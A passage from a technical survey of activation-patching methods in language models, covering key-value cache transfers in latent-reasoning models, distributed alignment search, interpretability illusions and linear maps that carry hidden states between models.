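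A low flip rate is weak evidence that a step is unimportant, because the model may recompute what the missing vector contributed. The experiment replaces only the vector fed into the step with zeros. The layers at that position and all later steps still attend to the problem and to the earlier steps. Zeros are also an unusual input, so some of the flips that did occur may reflect disruption rather than lost information.

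Li and colleagues also measured how far the effect of a deleted step reaches. They made the model answer immediately after each later step and compared its probabilities with those of an undisturbed run. When a model wrote out its reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next one. In the latent models, the strongest influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently ran from an early step straight to the last. The cache makes such jumps possible, and swapping only the vector passed from one step to the next does not block them.

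### Transplanting the whole series

Chang and colleagues moved the entire latent series from one problem into another, so the model had no latent steps left to recompute and only had to produce its answer. This changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning instead changed 95.0%.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a transfer of reasoning plans, based on a directional score of 48.3% for the latent series and 30.0% for written reasoning. They don't define the score in the main text. If it is the share of cases in which the probabilities moved towards the source's answer, then 48.3% is close to the 50% expected by chance.

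Other results in the same table are also evidence against a transferred plan. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers, more than replacing them with the series from a different problem did. More likely, these models take most of the information they need from the problem text. The latent vectors can still influence the answer, since a small edit to an early vector changed 24.1% of answers. But the researchers computed that edit to raise the probability of the correct answer, so the result shows that the model is sensitive to the vector without showing what the vector normally carries.

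The interpretation of the result also depends on what the transplant replaced. The paper's equations define the latent series as a list of input vectors. If Chang and colleagues replaced only those vectors, the model still computed the keys and values at the latent positions while attending to the target problem. The target's numbers could then have entered the cache at every layer, even though the whole series came from another run.

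### Turning 13 into 19

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT* (Suffix Cache Interchange Test), separated these possibilities by moving the hidden state and the parts of the cache independently. The suffix is the part of the cache that the latent steps write after the prompt.

In the target problem of their running example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. In the source problem, she ends up with 11 red balls and the same 8 blue ones, which makes 19. If the researchers move the right part of the source run's memory into the target run, the target run should answer 19.

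They run both problems up to the same latent step, replace the chosen part, and let the target run continue. They can copy three kinds of object, alone or together:

- the current hidden state, which is the vector that the model is about to pass on
- keys from the cache
- values from the cache

They can also take the keys and values from the latent steps only, from the prompt only, or from both.

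To score a transfer, they compute the log-probability of four candidate answers under teacher forcing. These are the target's answer (13), the expected new answer (19), the answer to the problem that supplied the 11 red balls, and a random answer. The transfer succeeds if 19 scores highest, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

After a patch at step 5, the model still has one latent step to compute, while after a patch at step 6 it goes straight to the answer. In both cases, Ding and colleagues can replace what several earlier steps have already stored, which a swap at a single late step cannot do.

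### Hidden state, keys and values

The main results come from CODI-GPT2, a 12-layer model with six latent steps. The table gives the share of transfers in which the expected new answer won. The first four rows combine three versions of the problem, about balls, books and coins, and the last two cover only the version about balls.

| Copied from the source run | After step 5 | After step 6 |
|---|---|---|
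| Hidden state | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| Keys and values of the last latent step, plus hidden state | 26.7% | 19.6% |
| Keys and values of the latent steps | 70.4% | 100.0% |
| Keys and values of the latent steps, plus hidden state | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Keys of the latent steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Values of the latent steps | 75.0% | 100.0% |

After step 5, the hidden state feeds into one more step, so copying it has some effect. After step 6, copying it never changed the answer to 19. Copying it then moved the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers by only 0.003, compared with 31.9 for copying the cache, so the answer hardly depends on this vector.

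If a researcher replaced only the hidden state after step 6, the model would still answer 13. By then it has stored keys and values for all its latent steps, and it computes the answer by attending to those. Replacing the hidden state can't change what earlier steps have already stored. The null result therefore shows only that this vector, at this point, is not the sole source of the information the model uses to answer. It doesn't show that the latent steps had no influence on the answer, or that the final state contained nothing about it. Only patching the cache can show what the stored keys and values contribute.

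The hidden state is one vector, while the cache holds 24 vectors for every position, a key and a value for each of the 12 layers. But this difference in size alone can't explain the results, because swapping the keys had no effect, even though they contain as many numbers as the values.

The source and target problems have the same wording, so the model probably has to attend to the same places in both. Keys only direct attention, so swapping them would change little. Ding and colleagues also caution that combining source values with target keys creates a state that no ordinary run would produce. The failed key swap shows that the keys aren't sufficient by themselves, but it doesn't show that the model can do without them.

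Smaller patches narrowed the location further. These percentages are for transfers after step 6:

- **Layers:** copying the values of the last four layers, without the hidden state, worked in 99.8% of cases, while copying those of the first eight worked in 0.6%. The first two of these last four layers accounted for most of the effect, with 88.7% by themselves.
- **Steps:** when the researchers copied the hidden state and the cache of the last latent step only, 20.3% of the transfers worked in this run of the test. With the last three steps or more, at least 98.4% did.
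- **Attention heads:** copying the values of the best single head in the last four layers worked in 2.3% of cases, the best five in 82.4% and the best eight in 96.8%. Eight random heads gave only 2.0%.

The information is therefore spread over several steps and heads but occupies a small part of the cache. Swapping only one position or head would have missed most of it.

The hidden state matters more in some other models. Ding and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 version of Sim-CoT, a related method that gives the latent steps extra supervision. When they copied only the late values and let this model generate freely, it gave the expected new answer in 63.6% of cases. Copying the hidden state as well raised this to 99.2%.

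The researchers also ran a small pilot with a model that could stop after three, four or five latent steps. The source and target runs often had different lengths, so they matched latent steps by counting back from the end. Copying the latent cache and the hidden state together worked for 47 of 48 pairs, while copying the cache alone worked for 27 and the hidden state alone for 14. A researcher who tested the cache and the hidden state only separately would not have found a reliable carrier.

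### Controls for the answer and its parts

The source problem's answer is 19, so the transfer might just copy a stored "19". To test this, Ding and colleagues used sources that match the intended one in only some respects. The figures are for the ball problems in CODI-GPT2, with late values and the hidden state copied after step 6.

| Source problem | Expected answer won |
|---|---|
| Intended source | 98.8% |
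| Same answer, different quantities | 40.0% |
| Same 11 red and 8 blue balls, but different starting and given-away numbers | 32.5% |
| Same 11 red balls, different number of blue balls | 17.5% |

The same-answer control also has the answer 19, for example from 9 red and 10 blue balls. If the values held only the finished answer, this source should have worked as well as the intended one, so the drop to 40.0% is strong evidence against that explanation. Changing the wording made almost no difference. When the source had the right quantities but was about books or coins, the expected answer won in 99.2% of cases.

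The partial-variable control, in the third row, reaches the same 11 from other numbers, such as 15 minus 4. Its failure is harder to explain, because this source leaves the same number of red balls, adds the same number of blue ones and has the same answer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the transferred values depend on the whole arithmetic context rather than on a reusable slot for the intermediate result.

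The four-way score forces a choice between candidates even when the model would have given none of them, so scores of 30 or 40% don't necessarily show that these sources transfer something useful. The researchers therefore also let the model generate its answer freely. It answered 19 or the equivalent in 96.7% of the ball problems with the intended source, and in none of them with the partial-variable source.

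In a version with random sampling, 86.7% of the answers after partial-variable transfers were outside the candidate set. The target's own numbers are still in its prompt, so the model may have combined some of them with the transferred ones and produced a total that fits neither problem. Ding and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be worth testing because it could show which quantities the values carry.

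### Matched corruption as a test of necessity

The transfers show that the late values are enough to bring in the new answer. Ding and colleagues also tested whether the model needs them for its original answer, by replacing parts of the target's cache with the same parts from a random problem. They call this matched corruption because the random problem has the same template and range of numbers as the target. The transfer counts as damaging if 13 no longer scores highest.

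Swapping in activations from another problem disrupts the model less than overwriting them with zeros, but it may underestimate how much the model depends on a region, because two problems with the same template share much of their structure.

After step 6, corrupting the late values left 13 as the winner in only 21.1% of cases. Corrupting the late keys or the values of the first eight layers never changed the winner. The damage was therefore specific to the late values, which had also transferred the answer. The researchers require a drop of at least 50 percentage points to show necessity, and CODI-GPT2 easily meets that threshold. In their Sim-CoT model, the original answer still won in 60.6% of cases, which they count as only partial support.

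This test overlaps with the original transfer, because a patch that turns 13 into 19 also removes 13. The corruption test adds evidence that patching from an unrelated source also damages the answer, while replacing other parts of the latent cache does not. It doesn't show that the model needs only the late values. When the researchers set the prompt's keys and values to zero, the original answer won in only 25.4% of cases.

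### When to interpret a failed transfer

A transfer is informative only if the model can solve both problems without a patch. If it can't answer 19 to the source problem, its states may contain no correct result to transfer, and a failed transfer gives no evidence about where a correct result would be stored. Ding and colleagues therefore require at least 80% accuracy on the unpatched source and target problems before they interpret any patch.

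They then name a part of the cache as the carrier if it transfers the answer in at least 80% of cases while the competing part does so in at most 25%. For their main results, they also require free generation to be consistent with this. Qwen3-4B failed the competence test, with 25 to 29% accuracy when choosing among four candidates, so they drew no conclusion about where it stores its results.

The exact thresholds had little effect on the results for the larger models that passed. The researchers varied the competence threshold from 70 to 90% and tried 16 combinations of the other two thresholds. None of the 12 main results for the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters changed, because nearly all the transfers either always worked or never did.

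### The carrier moves in larger models

In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the arithmetic again depended on the latent steps. Copying their keys and values always produced the expected answer, while copying the prompt's keys and values never did. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were reversed. The larger model also relied on the prompt's keys and values in every other task it could solve, including looking up an entry in a table and following a chain of relations.

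The prompt patch's success is unsurprising, because replacing the whole prompt's cache amounts to asking a different question. A random source's prompt cache also brought in that source's answer. Patching the latent steps transferred nothing, which is more informative.

Ding and colleagues tested the role of those steps in two further ways. They scored the candidate answers before the 8-billion-parameter model had taken its latent steps, and it already chose correctly in every arithmetic test. They also set the keys and values of the latent steps to zero after the model had finished them, which left all its answers unchanged. Zeroing the prompt's keys and values instead reduced accuracy to 41.7%. The experiments don't show whether the model works out the answer while processing the prompt or combines the numbers only when it answers.

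In such a model, replacing the hidden state at any one latent step would probably have no effect, even though the model solves the problem perfectly. The replacement does not change the prompt's keys and values, which already contain the information needed for the answer. This may explain why the transplants by Chang and colleagues changed so few answers, since they used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It would also fit the lower flip rates that Li and colleagues found with stronger base models.

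The difference may come more from the difficulty of the problems than from the size of the model. An 8-billion-parameter model has little need for six extra steps to compute 7 − 2 + 8. Harder problems that the model can solve only with its latent steps would better test whether larger models store intermediate results in those steps.

### One training run out of several

Only the original CODI-GPT2 checkpoint, the saved result of one training run, passed both the transfer test and the necessity test for the late values. Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI models from different random starting points. All three scored between 93.8 and 98.7% on the problems. But copying the values of the two layers that had mattered most in the original model worked in only 4.9 to 13.8% of cases.

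Copying the whole cache worked in 87 to 91% of cases, but copying only the latent-step part or only the prompt part worked in at most 43%. The answer in these three models therefore seems to depend on both parts together. The researchers also trained two models with 16 latent steps. Both were competent, but the latent steps carried the answer in one and the prompt carried it in the other. The training method therefore doesn't determine where a model keeps its intermediate results, and researchers have to locate them in each trained model.

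## Replacing only part of a state

Replacing a whole hidden state moves everything the source state holds. The state just before an answer may encode the result, the numbers behind it, the wording of the question and the next token, and a changed answer doesn't show which of these caused the change. Researchers can move less in two ways. They can blend the two states, or they can exchange only some of their coordinates. (The layer hybrids of Pochinkov and colleagues divided a transfer by layer, whereas these methods divide a single vector.)

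### What a half-strength blend does

One might expect a half-strength blend to have about half the effect of a full replacement. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that it often doesn't. They saved the states $h_A$ and $h_B$ at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer. They then ran prompt $A$ with a blend of the two and measured how far the top-layer state moved:

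$$d(\lambda) = \lVert F_A(h_A) - F_A((1-\lambda)h_A + \lambda h_B)\rVert$$

Here $F_A(h)$ is the top-layer state at the last position when the model runs on prompt $A$ with $h$ patched in. They computed this distance for 50 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed near either end of the range of $\lambda$ and jumped in between. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to $\lambda$. Janiak and colleagues call the areas of nearly constant output stable regions. They suggest that prompts with similar meanings share one, though the evidence for this is mostly six hand-picked pairs.

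The jump itself has broader support. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from books, it was sharper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and became sharper with training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

Later work suggests that the flat stretches depend on how the researcher changes and measures the state. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that models resist changes in some directions more than in others, and that the flat stretches are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. The paper also rotates the state towards the new direction, which keeps its length constant. A straight blend shortens the vector (to 71% of its length halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length), so part of its effect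 may come from the change in length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measured distances between states because plots of KL divergence tend to obscure the flat stretches.

The effect of a half-strength blend is therefore hard to interpret. If a blend at $\lambda = 0.5$ has 3% of the full effect, the source state may still carry everything the continuation needs, and the blend may just lie on the target's side of the jump. Likewise, a difference between two positions at $\lambda = 0.5$ may only reflect where their jumps occur. A mean effect of 50% is also ambiguous, because half the pairs could have switched completely and the other half not at all. Plotting the effect over the whole range of $\lambda$ for each pair avoids most of these problems.

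### Exchanging learned coordinates

A blend moves every coordinate by the same fraction. To move only one variable, a researcher has to know which part of the vector encodes it. Copying a few neurons rarely isolates a variable, because networks often spread information over overlapping directions, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns which directions encode the variable.

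The method multiplies both states by a matrix $Q$ that rotates the coordinate axes. It copies the first $k$ rotated coordinates from the source state $h_s$ into the target state $h_t$, then rotates the result back. If $M$ is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere, the new state is

$$h' = Q^\top\left[(I-M)\,Qh_t + M\,Qh_s\right]$$

Because $Q$ is a rotation, $Q^\top Q = I$, and the expression simplifies to $h' = h_t + Q^\top M Q\,(h_s - h_t)$. Only the first $k$ rows of $Q$ matter. If the columns of a matrix $R$ hold these rows, then $Q^\top M Q = RR^\top$, and

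$$h' = h_t + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_t)$$

The swap adds only the part of the difference between the states that lies in the chosen subspace. When $k$ equals the full dimension, the swap replaces the whole state. The rotation is a simple alignment map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) instead uses any invertible matrix $W$ and maps the result back with $W^{-1}$.

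To train the rotation, the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might follow. Suppose it computes $(a+b)\times c$ by storing $s = a+b$ and then multiplying. The target problem is $(2+3)\times 4 = 20$ and the source problem is $(1+6)\times 5 = 35$. If the target run took only $s$ from the source, the answer would be $7 \times 4 = 28$. This is the counterfactual answer $y^*$, and neither run gives it without a patch. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, with the model's own weights frozen, to make $y^*$ as likely as possible after the swap:

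$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^* \mid x_t;\, h')$$

Here $x_t$ is the target prompt, and the researcher averages the loss over many pairs of problems.

### A swap by hand

Suppose a state has two neurons. Later layers use their sum to determine the number of apples and their difference to determine the apples' colour. The target state is $(3, 1)$, with sum 4 and difference 2. The source state is $(2, 6)$, with sum 8 and difference −4.

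Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to the sum and one proportional to the difference:

$$z_t = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(4,\,2), \qquad z_s = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(8,\,-4)$$

Copying the first coordinate from the source gives $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(8,\,2)$. Rotating back gives

$$h' = \tfrac12(8+2,\; 8-2) = (5,\,3)$$

The new state has the source's sum, 8, and the target's difference, 2, so it combines the source's number of apples with the target's colour. Replacing the whole state would have moved the colour too. Copying only the first neuron would have given $(2, 1)$, whose sum and difference match neither run.

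### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for such swaps is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs in which the patched model gives the counterfactual answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i^*]$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's output after swap $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

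A high score can partly reflect the training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that swapping only the learned part often moves the answer further than swapping the whole state. In the two-neuron example above, copying the whole source state raises the sum by 4. Copying only the second neuron gives $(3, 6)$ and raises the sum by 5, because copying the first neuron would have lowered it by 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

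Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will find such parts. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS learned a direction at the last state before the output. Replacing only the part of the state along that direction moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole state. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. The problem can be hidden when results are measured by IIA, which counts an answer as switched no matter how far the swap has pushed it.

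Whole-state replacement is the recommended reference for a learned swap because it involves no training. This comparison works when the counterfactual answer is the same as the source's answer. In the example with 28, replacing the whole state should give 35 if the state carries the entire source problem, so the effect of that replacement is not a direct upper limit for the partial swap.

### Numbers written one digit at a time

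Learned coordinates let researchers take different parts of one state from different sources. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer model that accepts text and images. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so it must produce the 5 in "52" before the 2. The paper tests whether the state before the 5 already holds the whole number.

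The model solved additions and subtractions, presented as text or images, with answers from 0 to 99. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, the researchers used DAS to learn a 22-dimensional subspace of the 3,840-dimensional state at layer 43, at the last position before the answer. They trained the subspace so that swapping in the source's values would make the source's full answer likely. After the swap, the model freely generated that answer in 69.3 to 86.2% of cases.

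They then split the subspace according to how the output layer computes digit logits. That layer has one vector for each of the ten digits, and a digit's logit depends on how well the state aligns with its vector. Once their average is subtracted, the ten vectors span nine dimensions, which determine the differences between the digit logits. They rotated the subspace so that a nine-dimensional readout part, $D$, contains all of its overlap with these dimensions. The remaining 13 dimensions form a hidden part, $L$, which is perpendicular to the nine digit dimensions. Changing $L$ therefore has no direct effect on which digit the model prefers next, although the layers above 43 can still convert $L$ into a digit preference.

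The experiment takes $D$ from a problem with answer $y$ and $L$ from one with answer $\tilde y$:

$$h' = h_t + \Pi_D(h_y - h_t) + \Pi_L(h_{\tilde y} - h_t)$$

where $\Pi_D$ and $\Pi_L$ keep only the component of a vector that lies in each part. If $D$ comes from 52 and $L$ from 67, the model should write 5 now and 7 next, giving the hybrid 57. The table gives the results for sources that differ in both digits, in percent of cases.

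| What the swap changed | Answer $y$ (52) | Hybrid (57) | Target's original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ and $L$, both from 52 | 74.5 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| $D$ from 52, $L$ from 67 | 4.7 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| $D$ only | 10.4 | 7.5 | 17.4 |
| $L$ only | 4.4 | 1.2 | 75.9 |

The mixed swap produced the hybrid in 51.6% of cases. The tens digit followed $D$ in 83.9% of cases and the units digit followed $L$ in 57.7%, compared with 10% by chance. If the two digits followed their sources independently, the hybrid would appear in about 48% of cases, so these two rates account for most of the 51.6%. The failures to produce the hybrid come mainly from the units digit, which was right in only 77.9% of cases even when both parts came from the same number.

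### The random control and the missing hybrid

As a control, Juan and colleagues took $L$ from an unrelated number. This also produced a hybrid, with the unrelated number's units digit, in 49.1% of cases. Because the control still inserts a real number, this result is further evidence that the units digit can follow whatever number $L$ carries.

The same control gives a very different figure when the two sources share their first digit, as 52 and 57 do. Taking $L$ from 57 gave 57 in 69.2% of cases, while taking it from an unrelated number gave 57 in only 8.9%, which is close to chance because about one number in ten ends in 7. The 8.9% is how often the model wrote the originally chosen number, while the 49.1% is how often it wrote a hybrid with the unrelated number's digit, so the two results are compatible.

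The result of swapping $L$ alone is harder to explain. If $L$ set the units digit by itself, a target with the answer 31 should often have become 37. Instead, the model kept its original answer in 75.9% of cases. $L$ seems to redirect the units digit mainly when $D$ has also changed. Perhaps the rest of the prompt's states support the original units digit as long as the model has written the original tens digit, and have less influence otherwise. Changing only $D$ should give the new tens digit with the target's old units digit, which is 51 in this example, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

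The researchers also traced how the units digit reaches the output. They made the mixed swap with two sources that share a first digit, supplied that digit by teacher forcing, and made no further changes. At the next position, the model's top choice was the units digit from $L$'s source in 77.6% of cases. The swap can affect the position where the model writes this digit only through the key-value cache. Within the digit directions at that position, the cosine similarity between the swap's effect and the natural difference between the two numbers rose from 0.11 at layer 44 to 0.72 at layer 45.

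This is good evidence that the state before the first digit carries information about the second, and that the model can use it one step later. It is weaker evidence for a separate store of the number. DAS had trained the subspace on both digits, so once the researchers separated out the directions for the current digit, the rest was likely to contain whatever controls the next one. They say that their data don't show that $L$ is a dedicated subspace for the second digit.

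When the test was repeated in Ministral-3-14B for sources with the same first digit, the subspace controlled the full answer less well. Swapping in both parts from one number gave that number in 28.6% of cases, and taking $L$ from the other number gave the other number in 31.3%. The division between the two digits therefore appears in a second model family, but the swap usually failed to set the full answer.

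### When the alignment map can be any function

DAS allows only rotations. In principle, one could train any invertible function $\phi$ to translate the state into a space whose coordinates stand for variables, swap some of them, and translate back with $\phi^{-1}$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on $\phi$, a successful alignment tells us almost nothing. Their theorem has five premises:

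1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these premises, some function $\phi$ aligns the network perfectly with any algorithm for the task, for all swaps that take their values from real inputs. The argument runs roughly as follows. Since every input has its own state (2), $\phi$ can identify the input and assign each variable the value that the algorithm gives it. Each swap then produces a combination of values for which the algorithm prescribes an output. Some state leads to that output (3), so $\phi^{-1}$ can map the combination to that state. Because of countability (1), all these assignments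 can be made without collisions. The order of the variables (4) lets them fit into the layers, and the network's unpatched outputs already match the algorithm's (5). Such a $\phi$ works like a lookup table and contains the algorithm itself.

The premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second premise almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory because an output layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

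The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used Pythia models on sentences where one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm they tested for stored which of two orders the names came in. With a non-linear map, even untrained models reached 100% IIA, and the alignment also worked for models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Since an untrained model doesn't implement the algorithm, the score reflected what the map had learned.

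### Linearity, held-out values and deliberate non-linearity

Most researchers respond by keeping the map linear. In the same Pythia model, linear maps approached perfect IIA only by the end of training and roughly followed the model's own performance. They therefore seem more informative than the eight-layer map, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy.

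Using a linear map also assumes that the model encodes the variable along straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that there was no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cited small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear.

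A second safeguard is to test on values that were not used in training. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its IIA was low when the names were also new. An ordinary split into training and test examples would have missed this problem. Juan and colleagues used different problems for training and testing, but did not hold out any of the possible answers from DAS training. They also ran a tougher test, applying subspaces learned on text to images and the reverse. For the same operation, a transferred subspace recovered 53.2% of the effect of one learned on the format being tested, or 91.4% after they fitted a rotation and a change of scale.

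Some researchers deliberately use non-linear maps. In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) trained an invertible neural network with interchange interventions to control whether a model refuses a request. A linear map trained with the same objective did far worse. The non-linear map was largely ineffective in early layers and worked best in the middle ones, which Kim takes as evidence that such a map cannot create an effect wherever it is applied. That is a reasonable reply to the theorem, but the results could also differ between layers because training finds a solution more easily in some than in others. Repeating the training on a model with random weights would be a more direct check.

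### The dispute over dormant pathways

Keeping the map linear does not rule out every misleading swap. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues describe a network with three hidden neurons in which a swap along one direction works through a pathway that the network normally leaves unused. With simple weights, the neurons and the output are

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

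The first neuron contains the input but has no connection to the output. The second affects the output but is always zero, and the third does all the work. Take a target with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 5$, so that the states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. A swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ gives

$$h' = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,\,2,\,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output now matches the source's, although the third neuron hasn't changed. The difference in the first neuron has activated the second, which no ordinary input does. The network never normally computes its answer this way, though a researcher might conclude from the result that it stores $x$ in this direction.

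Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the disconnected component from the direction and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. If most of the effect had survived, that would be evidence against an illusion. The second is to compare how much ordinary states vary along the connected and disconnected components. A connected component that barely varies is probably dormant.

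Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. (Geiger co-authored both papers.) According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues saw nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the later layers ignore. Whole-state replacement copies such directions too, and a model that spreads a variable over many neurons may well place part of it in them.

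The disagreement depends largely on what a swap is supposed to establish. The toy example is a valid success if the claim is only that exchanging these coordinates makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts, but the stronger claim, that the network normally computes its answer through them, is false. Most researchers who locate a variable seem to intend the stronger claim, which requires the checks. Copying only the first two neurons would expose the illusion here, because the output then stays at 1. Comparing the swap with whole-state replacement would not, because both change the output from 1 to 5.

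*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that doesn't need a dormant pathway. Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence's subject is male (−1) or female (+1), and another determines whether the next verb is singular (below zero) or plural (above zero). "The man next to the counter" might have the state $(-1, -0.5)$, and the same phrase with "woman" the state $(1, -0.5)$. Replacing the first state's component along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ with the second's adds $(1, 1)$ and gives $(0, 0.5)$, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although neither English nor the model has such a rule.

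Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature because it connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that affects the output. They found such features with linear maps in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers. In the example with "man" and "woman", the supposed rule can be refuted without patching, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. That check would not catch a parasite feature whose algorithm gives the same outputs as the model on ordinary inputs.

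## Linear maps that carry states between models

The rotations learned in distributed alignment search change the coordinates within one model. An alignment map can also connect two models, so a researcher can save a state from one and use it in the other. The map is necessary because separately trained models use different coordinates and often vectors of different sizes. Such a map is easy to fit, but it is harder to tell whether the second model can use the mapped state.

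### How to fit the map

A researcher runs both models on the same text and saves a state from each at every token. This gives $N$ pairs, with $h_s^{(i)}$ from the source model and $h_t^{(i)}$ from the target model. Regression then finds a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ that predict one from the other:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W h_s^{(i)} + b - h_t^{(i)} \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

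With $\mu = 0$, this is ordinary least squares. With $\mu > 0$, it is ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so keeps the map stable along directions that barely vary in the training text. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the source and target states with their averages $\bar h_s$ and $\bar h_t$ subtracted, the solution is

$$W^\top = (X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad b = \bar h_t - W \bar h_s$$

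A map with a constant $b$ is affine, but most papers call it linear. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) fitted ridge maps between Qwen3 models on about 46,700 token positions per pair and chose $\mu$ on validation data.

The pairing requires both models to cut the text into the same tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and the other splits it in three, the first two pieces have no obvious partner. This problem doesn't arise for the language models below, because both models in each pair come from the same family and share a tokeniser.

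The researcher also has to choose which layers to map between. One option is to match relative depth, as Vitenko did, for instance layer 20 of 28 with layer 26 of 36. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose states correlated best with those of the fixed layer.

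Normalisation determines which errors the regression penalises most. On raw states, it mainly fits the coordinates that vary most. If the researcher scales the target states to unit length, the map learns their direction but not their length, and the researcher has to restore the length before inserting the result. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained their map on unit-length targets. Its outputs had an average length of 0.85, while the receiving model's own states averaged 68.7.

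### A larger model reads a smaller one

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried transferring states between language models, because a larger model might describe the contents of a smaller model's states better. They fitted affine maps between layers of models from the same family. Next-token decoding worked best when the state moved between corresponding layers and when it went into an early layer of the larger model.

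They also repeated the test in which a model describes a name from its hidden state. They used 200 very popular and 200 obscure names and scored each description by its overlap with the one on Wikipedia. For both groups, states from Vicuna 7B generally gave better descriptions in Vicuna 13B than in Vicuna 7B itself. The benefit was smaller in the Pythia family because the smaller model was already better at the task than the larger one.

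These results show that some content survives a linear map, although Vicuna 13B may have supplied part of each description from its own knowledge.

### A close fit and a failed transfer

Zhang and Xin tested whether one model could pass a step of reasoning to another as a vector instead of as text, with Pythia-160M as the sender and Pythia-410M as the receiver. The 396 test questions each came with a context and required several steps of reasoning.

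Both models read the context and the question. The researchers translated the sender's states at layer 8 and inserted them at layer 16 of the receiver, two thirds of the way up in each model. They seem to have done this at every position of the prompt, since their protocol requires the two token sequences to match exactly. The receiver's lower layers then still use its own states, but the layers above have only translated states for the whole prompt. This is a much larger intervention than replacing the state at one position.

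The map was good by the usual measures. On unit-length states, it reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and explained 88% of the variance.

The score is the share of outputs that contain the correct answer as a complete word or phrase. The intervals are 95% intervals, and the changes are in percentage points.

| What the receiver gets at layer 16 | Answer present | Change from no transfer |
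|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | – |
| Its own states | 8.8% | 0.0 |
| Translated states, added at strength 0.01 | 9.3% | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.3) |
| Translated states, blended in at 0.3 | 4.9% | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.4) |
| Translated states as replacement | 0.3% | −8.6 (−10.2 to −7.0) |
| The same, rescaled to the receiver's length | 0.8% | −8.1 (−9.7 to −6.6) |
| Translated states from another question | 0.5% | −8.6 (−10.4 to −7.0) |
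| Random vectors of the receiver's length | 0.0% | −8.8 (−10.5 to −7.2) |
| Zeros | 0.3% | −8.6 (−11.6 to −6.1) |

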